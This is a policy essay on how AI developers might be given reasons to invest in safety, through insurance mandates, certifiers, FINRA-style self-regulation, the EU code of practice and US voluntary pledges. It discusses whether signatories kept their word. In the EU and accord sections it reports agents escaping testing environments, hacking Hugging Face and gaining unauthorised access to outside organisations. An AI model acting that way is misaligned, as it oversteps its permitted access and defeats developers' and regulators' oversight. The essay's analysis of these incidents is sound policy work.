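Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. Spending $300 million a year would halve this risk, preventing $500 million a year in expected harm. For the table, suppose also that the insurer charges exactly the losses it expects to pay and can see whether the developer has reduced the risk.

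| | No insurance | $500 million of cover | $100 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's expected yearly cost | $100 million | $105 million | $1 billion |
| Saving from halving the risk | $50 million | $52.5 million | $500 million |
| Does it spend $300 million on safety? | No | No | Yes |

Only full cover gives the developer a reason to act, but no developer would buy it voluntarily. It would cost $1 billion a year, but the loss it covers costs the developer an average of only $100 million, because the rest falls on other people. This is the best argument for a mandate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends one limited to catastrophic risks, leaving routine ones to the market. It would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers, and rule out pure captives, in which a company insures itself through its own subsidiary and no outsider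 has money at stake.

It is hard to find anyone to provide so much cover. Thomas points out that private insurers offer nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that the government provides another tier above that. A policy of this size would barely change the developer's calculation, as the table shows, though the insurer might still require some cheap precautions to protect its own $500 million.

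Insurers may not know which precautions to require. Thomas gives the example of insurance against computer break-ins, which for decades did little to improve security. Insurers have recently had more success, mostly by getting customers to adopt well-known measures such as prompt software updates. This suggests that insurance can bring careless companies up to an ordinary standard, but frontier developers need to find out what the standard should be. Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a national database of AI incidents, because insurers lack the loss records they need to set prices. It also recommends that Congress prepare a public backstop for losses too large for the private market.

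AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money that a separate legal entity holds in safe assets, and the developer pays them regular interest for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose their money. The collateral guarantees that the money exists, an advantage over an insurer's promise, but investors would have no better data than insurers for judging the risk. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence, and they might have to, since a developer has no more reason to buy this protection voluntarily than to buy ordinary insurance.

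### Customers who want proof

A safety certificate might also bring members business. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, expects large companies to demand audits before they buy AI models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Ball thinks that a certificate with some government backing could matter more to developers than an ordinary fine, because they hope to sell to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses. This benefit costs the public nothing, and outsiders cannot get it as long as customers have no other way to judge a model's safety.

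Tsoy's model of one AI provider and several competing business customers gives some idea of what the benefit is worth. The customers bear the direct losses from accidents, such as damage to a travel agency's reputation when its chatbot gives bad legal advice. A safer AI model reduces those losses, so the provider can charge more for it.

The provider's share of the gain depends on its bargaining power. Suppose a safety improvement costs the provider 6 and is worth 1 to each of ten customers. If the provider can capture half of the gain through higher subscription fees, it earns only 5, less than the cost, so it does not make the improvement. The ten customers would pay 6 between them, but they negotiate separately and each would rather leave the cost to the others. A safety institution could solve this problem by collecting money from business customers and spending it on improvements that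 all of them want.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes, where customers' reason to pay for safety is weaker. A bank will pay extra for an AI model that gives its clients accurate information. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon, since the bank would be only one of millions of victims. A certificate could cover both kinds of danger, but if customers care only about the everyday ones, certifiers will compete to test for those.

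### Permission to cooperate

Developers could save money by sharing safety research. If three of them would each spend $30 million developing the same set of tests, they could develop it together for $10 million each. But Ball warns that companies that share such information directly may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A certifier or a government body could pass the information between them, which would be a further benefit for members.

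Agreeing to slow down is probably legally riskier than sharing tests, because it directly limits how fast rivals compete. Yet Thomas argues that developers will keep sacrificing some safety to competition until they can coordinate without breaking antitrust law. A statutory exemption for members of an approved institution would let them do so, and outsiders could not get it. Customers would be harmed if companies used the exemption to keep prices high or delay better products. This danger seems small for shared tests. It is much greater for a common limit on speed, though judging by Gan's model of the AI race, that kind of agreement would also reduce the risk most. A legislature that wanted to allow such limits would need a public body to approve them.

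### Membership as the price of doing business

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, combines legal cover with public approval. Member fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises it. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules, though minor changes take effect at once and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC can also require that most of FINRA's directors come from outside the industry. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently ban members. Because Congress set up this structure by law, competing brokers can agree on common standards without breaking antitrust law.

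Thomas proposes the same arrangement for AI. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory body, which would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum. For example, if a new model scored above a set level on the body's test for biological risk, the developer would have to run further safety tests before release. If the developer skipped them, the body could suspend the model and impose a fine.

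This would make expulsion a serious threat. In the earlier model of a single developer, losing membership was too small a penalty to prevent cheating. If an expelled developer had to close, it would lose the whole value of its business. The penalty might even be too large to use. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each rich and politically influential, and banning one could disrupt the many businesses that relied on its models.

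The members could also write rules that suited themselves. In 1994 a scandal over how dealers quoted share prices led the government to require more public representation on the boards of such bodies. Thomas thinks a dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, and that rules designed to keep out newcomers matter less when a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. The second point seems too optimistic, because a newcomer that can raise billions for computing power may still be unable to wait a year for its rivals to approve its safety tests.

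Joining a body like this is mandatory, even though companies help write the rules, because a developer could lawfully stay out only by leaving the frontier business. The FRONTIER Act would also be a mandate, although developers could choose their certifier. A liability shield leaves developers free to decline certification, but the state can pressure them by putting outsiders at a greater disadvantage. If a new law raised the expected cost of misuse suits from $100 million a year to $2 billion, a developer might feel it had little choice but to get a certificate.

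When membership is mandatory, a developer can no longer avoid bad rules by staying out, so it matters more who writes and approves them. Letting developers vote on the rules may still help, since the groups in the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues cooperated more under binding rules they had chosen themselves.

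## Have AI developers joined, and have they kept their word?

Most leading AI developers have signed most of the safety schemes that governments have offered them, but it is much harder to tell whether signing changed what they did. Europe and the United States make a useful comparison because developers can use the European code to comply with a binding law, while no federal law backs the American pledges.

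### What Europe offered companies that signed

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models above the Act's "systemic risk" threshold must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and apply whether or not a company has signed the code of practice that came out three weeks earlier.

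A company that signs can show that it meets these duties by following the code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how its treatment differs from an outsider's:

| | Company follows the code | Company stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Following the code | Other adequate means, such as a comparison of its own measures with the code's |
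| Focus of enforcement | Whether it follows the code | Whether its own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and for access to models | No increase | Possibly more, throughout a model's life |
| Fines | The Commission may reduce them because of the code | No such reduction |

The European Commission also promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But following the code, unlike following an official European technical standard, does not create a legal presumption that a company has obeyed the Act. A signatory could do everything in the code and still have to argue that it had complied with the Act.

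Suppose obeying the Act costs a developer 10 whether or not it signs the code. Proving compliance costs 1 with the code and 4 without it, since a developer that hasn't signed has to explain its own approach and answer more questions. If the code also includes measures beyond the Act that cost 2, signing costs 13 and staying out costs 14, so the developer signs. If the extra measures cost 5, signing costs 16 and the developer stays out. The participation condition is easier to meet here than in a scheme with no law behind it, because no company may lawfully ignore the Act and so the code only has to be cheaper than complying some other way.

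The Commission could also have imposed common rules on every developer if the code had not been ready by August 2, 2025. Companies that disliked the code therefore had some reason to help finish it.

Signing carried little risk at first, because the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules until August 2, 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, would assume good faith if a new signatory took time to carry out all its commitments. A company may also withdraw its signature at any time. A developer could have signed in 2025, enjoyed a year of goodwill and left just before enforcement began, so its signature was weak evidence that it meant to keep the rules later.

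### Who signed and who refused

In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 organisations that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms. Only the few developers of the most advanced models need the safety chapter, so we can learn little about safety from the length of the list. No major Chinese developer was on it.

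Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It has to prove some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, and it gets none of the code's benefits there. In the example above, this would make sense for a company that found the extra measures easy to adopt in one chapter and burdensome in the other two. xAI's choice also shows that a developer can object to the code for reasons that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

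Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on the day the Commission issued its guidelines. In *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kroet quotes his complaint that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties" and goes far beyond the Act. Kaplan also warned that the code would hold back frontier model development in Europe and the European companies that build on those models.

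The Commission said signing would bring legal certainty, while Meta complained of uncertainty, and they could both be right. A signatory knew which measures the Commission would look for, but it also took on commitments that were not in the law, and nobody yet knew how strictly officials would interpret them. Meta's complaint would make sense if the extra measures were a greater burden than the paperwork that signing saved. But a company has reason to exaggerate its burden while regulators are still deciding how to enforce the rules. Meta also remained bound by the Act, so its refusal to sign isn't evidence that it planned to be less careful.

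A year later Meta did sign a European code, one that helps companies comply with the Act's requirement to mark and label AI-generated content. That requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission lists Meta among the signatories to the code's section for companies that build AI systems. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and 266 had signed by November 18.

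The labelling code has narrower requirements than the general-purpose code, so complying with it may have been less of a burden for Meta. Meta may also have become more cautious as enforcement drew near, or changed its mind about European regulation. Two decisions by one company aren't enough to establish which explanation is correct, but they do show that Meta is willing to sign a voluntary code under the AI Act when the terms suit it.

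### Did signatories get lighter treatment?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI companies in Europe, had found the regulator very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office expected companies to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. If officials measure every company against those chapters, a company gains less by not signing than it might expect.

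Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some developers had not received these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required form about their training data or had not answered informal requests.

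Virkkunen cited dialogue and missing information as the reasons, not whether a company had signed. Signing may have helped indirectly, since signatories have regular opportunities to talk to the AI Office, but companies that refused to sign can talk to officials too. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so nobody outside the Commission can count how many requests went to signatories and how many to non-signatories.

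Signing did not spare OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny by the AI Office. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

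In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By December 6 the Commission was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could begin that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

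The Commission's promise to concentrate on whether signatories followed the code did not rule out inquiries after an accident. A fairer test of the promise would compare signatories and non-signatories with similar records. Meta allows a rough comparison, because it had refused to sign the code and disclosed a testing incident of its own in the summer. The press reports about the inquiries name OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta. This gives no sign that Meta fared worse, but its incident may have been less serious, and the Commission may have questioned Meta without saying so.

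It is also unclear whether the Act applies when a model escapes during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over pre-release testing. If they are right, the code may not help much, because the Commission enforces it only as a way of complying with the Act.

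### What would keep a European signatory honest?

Unlike most voluntary schemes, the European code has serious penalties behind it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask it to withdraw a model from the market. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the Commission caught half of all violations and always imposed the maximum, the fine would deter any violation worth less than €300 million to the company. If it caught only a tenth, the figure would fall to €60 million. Fines under American state laws are far smaller.

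Developers that break the EU AI Act may be unlikely to get caught. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, describes an open letter from three other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The newsletter also reports criticism that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

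One of the code's rewards, less inspection, could make this worse. The Commission tells developers that don't sign to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Suppose signing lowers the chance that a developer's violation is caught from 50% to 30%. A €600 million fine would then deter only violations worth less than €180 million. Less inspection would therefore help meet the participation condition but make the compliance condition harder to meet. The American 33/50 programme had the same problem if, as Innes and Sam estimated, joining reduced the number of inspections. But signatories also commit to being open about their safety measures, which could make violations easier to find. Which effect is larger depends on whether the AI Office reads and tests what signatories send.

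The incidents of 2026 do not settle whether the code has made anyone safer. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it and lost control of their agents, but so did Meta, which had not signed. We also hear mostly about incidents that companies disclose, so a developer that looks hard for them and reports them all will have a worse public record than one that doesn't look. If the code encourages companies to report more, signatories could appear less safe even if the code is making them safer.

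We can't credit the code with signatories' safety work, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had written safety policies before it existed, and the Act would have required much of the same work anyway. The clearest evidence of the code's effect would be a measure that a company adopted because of the code and that the Act alone would not have required. Nobody has yet published a systematic search for such measures.

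### The American pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to report publicly on what the models could and could not do, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, for a total of 16.

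The participation condition was easy to meet. The companies got a public ceremony and some goodwill in return for broadly worded promises, with no penalty for breaking them. Several were already doing part of what they promised. OpenAI, for instance, had published a safety report on GPT-4 four months earlier.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies against the eight commitments, using a detailed scoring guide and what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average company got just over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

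These scores measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as keeping a promise. A company that has excellent security but does not disclose it gets the same zero as a company with none. Some secrecy is sensible, because detailed descriptions of a company's defences would help thieves. A company could also score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignore. But when a promise becomes burdensome, a company has little reason to keep it if outsiders cannot check, so low scores are a bad sign even if some of the silent companies behaved well.

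The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. That would require scores from before July 2023, or scores for similar companies that never signed. The second comparison is almost impossible because nearly every major American developer signed. All 16 companies made the same promises and faced no penalties for breaking them, yet their scores varied widely, so something other than the commitments must explain much of what each company did. The larger and better-known developers may have had more reason to fear embarrassment, or more staff to write safety reports.

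### Testing models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US government's testing centre, CAISI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements give government scientists access to major new models before and after release. CAISI cannot stop a release, and a developer may end its cooperation.

Developers have their own reasons to take part. Government experts know things about weapons and foreign hackers that companies cannot easily learn elsewhere, and the testing is free. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

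The repair is better evidence of changed behaviour than a signature, because we can trace it to the test. But fixing these flaws was also in OpenAI's interest, since an attacker could have used them against its customers. It would be harder for a developer to act on a test result if that meant delaying a profitable model for months to protect people who are not its customers. The public rarely learns what developers did about CAISI's results, so we can't say how often they have faced that choice.

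In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which expanded the government's role in testing while keeping it voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

1. National security agencies develop a classified test of how good a model is at cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached the threshold.
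3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before anyone else gets them.
4. The first outside users are "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The government finished the detailed framework by August 3. An official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details of its contents.

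A 30-day delay would cost a developer about a quarter of a model's sales if the model would normally sell for four months before being replaced and its successor still arrived on schedule. The loss is smaller if the government's tests run at the same time as the company's own, or if every rival waits equally long. A developer that waits while others don't is in the position of the careful company in the first table of two rivals.

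Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to judge this drawback before joining. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. A developer faces some unknown chance of a needless delay, which is an undeserved penalty in the terms of the earlier model. There are good reasons to classify the tests themselves, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons apply less to the criteria for trusted partners, which the Federation wants the government to publish.

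The public cannot tell whether a developer has kept an agreement whose terms are secret. A developer could give the government a model late, or give it a weaker version than the one it sells, and only the government could notice.

Governments can put pressure on companies to join even a voluntary programme. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. The government buys AI systems and decides on matters such as chip exports and data centres, so a company may not want to disappoint it. Such pressure can replace the threat of a law for a while, but it is less predictable because it depends on what the current officials want.

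### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should establish:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking other systems.
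- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The meetings themselves could be useful, since rivals who see each other's precautions have less reason to assume that their competitors are neglecting safety.

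The accord includes no fines and creates no new legal requirements. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to send their findings to the government or the public. A director who reads a damning report might well insist on changes, particularly if ignoring it could later look bad in court. But a board also answers to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late.

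A company that broke its word would mainly risk its reputation, and only if the public found out. The earlier model of a single developer suggests that this risk deters cheating only when cheating brings little profit. The wording makes cheating even harder to prove. Rugaber and colleagues report that some critics found the language vague, and companies and critics could disagree about what terms such as "robust internal controls" require. Regulators might treat a clear lie about an audit as deception, as they can under the data privacy scheme described earlier, but weak controls would be hard to prosecute.

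The threat of a federal law was weak when the companies signed. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, but on the same day Trump promised never to stifle the technology and rejected calls for restrictions. The threat may have grown since. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, notes that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. If the threat matters as much as it does in the models, the companies should now take the accord more seriously than they did in September. Trump could still veto a law, so the change may be small.

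The accord is too recent to tell whether the companies have kept it. When an audit takes place, it may also be hard to tell whether the accord led to it, because according to Rugaber and colleagues the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Three of the six had disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests, and Anthropic alone had reported four. These three had strong reasons to improve their controls whether or not they signed the accord.

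### One company's choices

Meta's decisions give us a way to compare several schemes while holding the company constant.

| Scheme | Binding law behind it? | Meta's decision |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | Signed |
| EU general-purpose code, July 2025 | Yes | Refused |
| US model review, as of June 2026 | No | Had not joined |
| EU labelling code, by July 2026 | Yes | Signed |
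| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Signed |

Meta accepted one code under the AI Act and refused the other, so the backing of a binding law doesn't predict whether it joined. The terms seem to matter more. The schemes it signed require labels on AI-generated content, general promises, or audits that report to its own board. The two it declined or delayed would have given officials detailed commitments to enforce or early access to its models. This is what we would expect if Meta joined when joining required little of it, in which case its signatures would be poor evidence of how much it was willing to give up for safety.

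Five decisions over three years can't establish this. Meta's leaders, products and relations with the US government changed during that time, and the company may have had legal objections to particular clauses. Still, the pattern matches the earlier warning that a scheme can attract more members by requiring less of them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers also publish their own safety policies, which are often more detailed than anything they have signed with a government. Some of these policies have become weaker or more conditional.

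In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce any adjustment, and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

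Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a unilateral promise to stop training more powerful models if the company could not show that its safeguards were adequate. The company argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful rivals carried on. The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on the risks of its models.

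It would be unfair to call these changes simple breaches of promise, because both companies had always reserved the right to revise their policies and both announced the revisions. But a promise is most useful when keeping it means giving something up, and the revisions reduced what the companies might have to give up. People who had relied on the old promises, including employees and legislators, could reasonably feel let down.

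The earlier models partly support the companies' reasoning. A developer that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do will be tempted to break its promise, and rivals may not believe it. The pledges in Han and colleagues' race model were also conditional. A conditional pledge can even encourage caution, if a rival understands that its own carelessness will lower everyone's standards.

That only works if the condition is clear and both sides can see whether it has been met. OpenAI and Anthropic each judge their rivals' conduct themselves, and have an interest in concluding that those rivals are careless. The clauses also become easier to trigger as the industry grows. If a developer has five rivals and each has an independent 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without good safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. If each company's policy allows it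 to respond to the least careful competitor, that competitor could gain a lot of influence over everyone's safety.

A conditional promise would be stronger if someone other than the developer decided when the condition was met. CAISI or an independent evaluator could compare companies' safeguards and publish the results. A developer could also promise to return to its stricter rules once its rivals improved, so that one careless release did not lower standards permanently.

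Developers sometimes hold back without a rule that forces them to. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Delaying a product costs more than signing a document, so the halt is better evidence of caution than anything OpenAI signed. It is not clear evidence that voluntary commitments work, because by then OpenAI's agents had hacked another company and European regulators were asking questions, so the company might have halted the rollout even if it had never signed anything.
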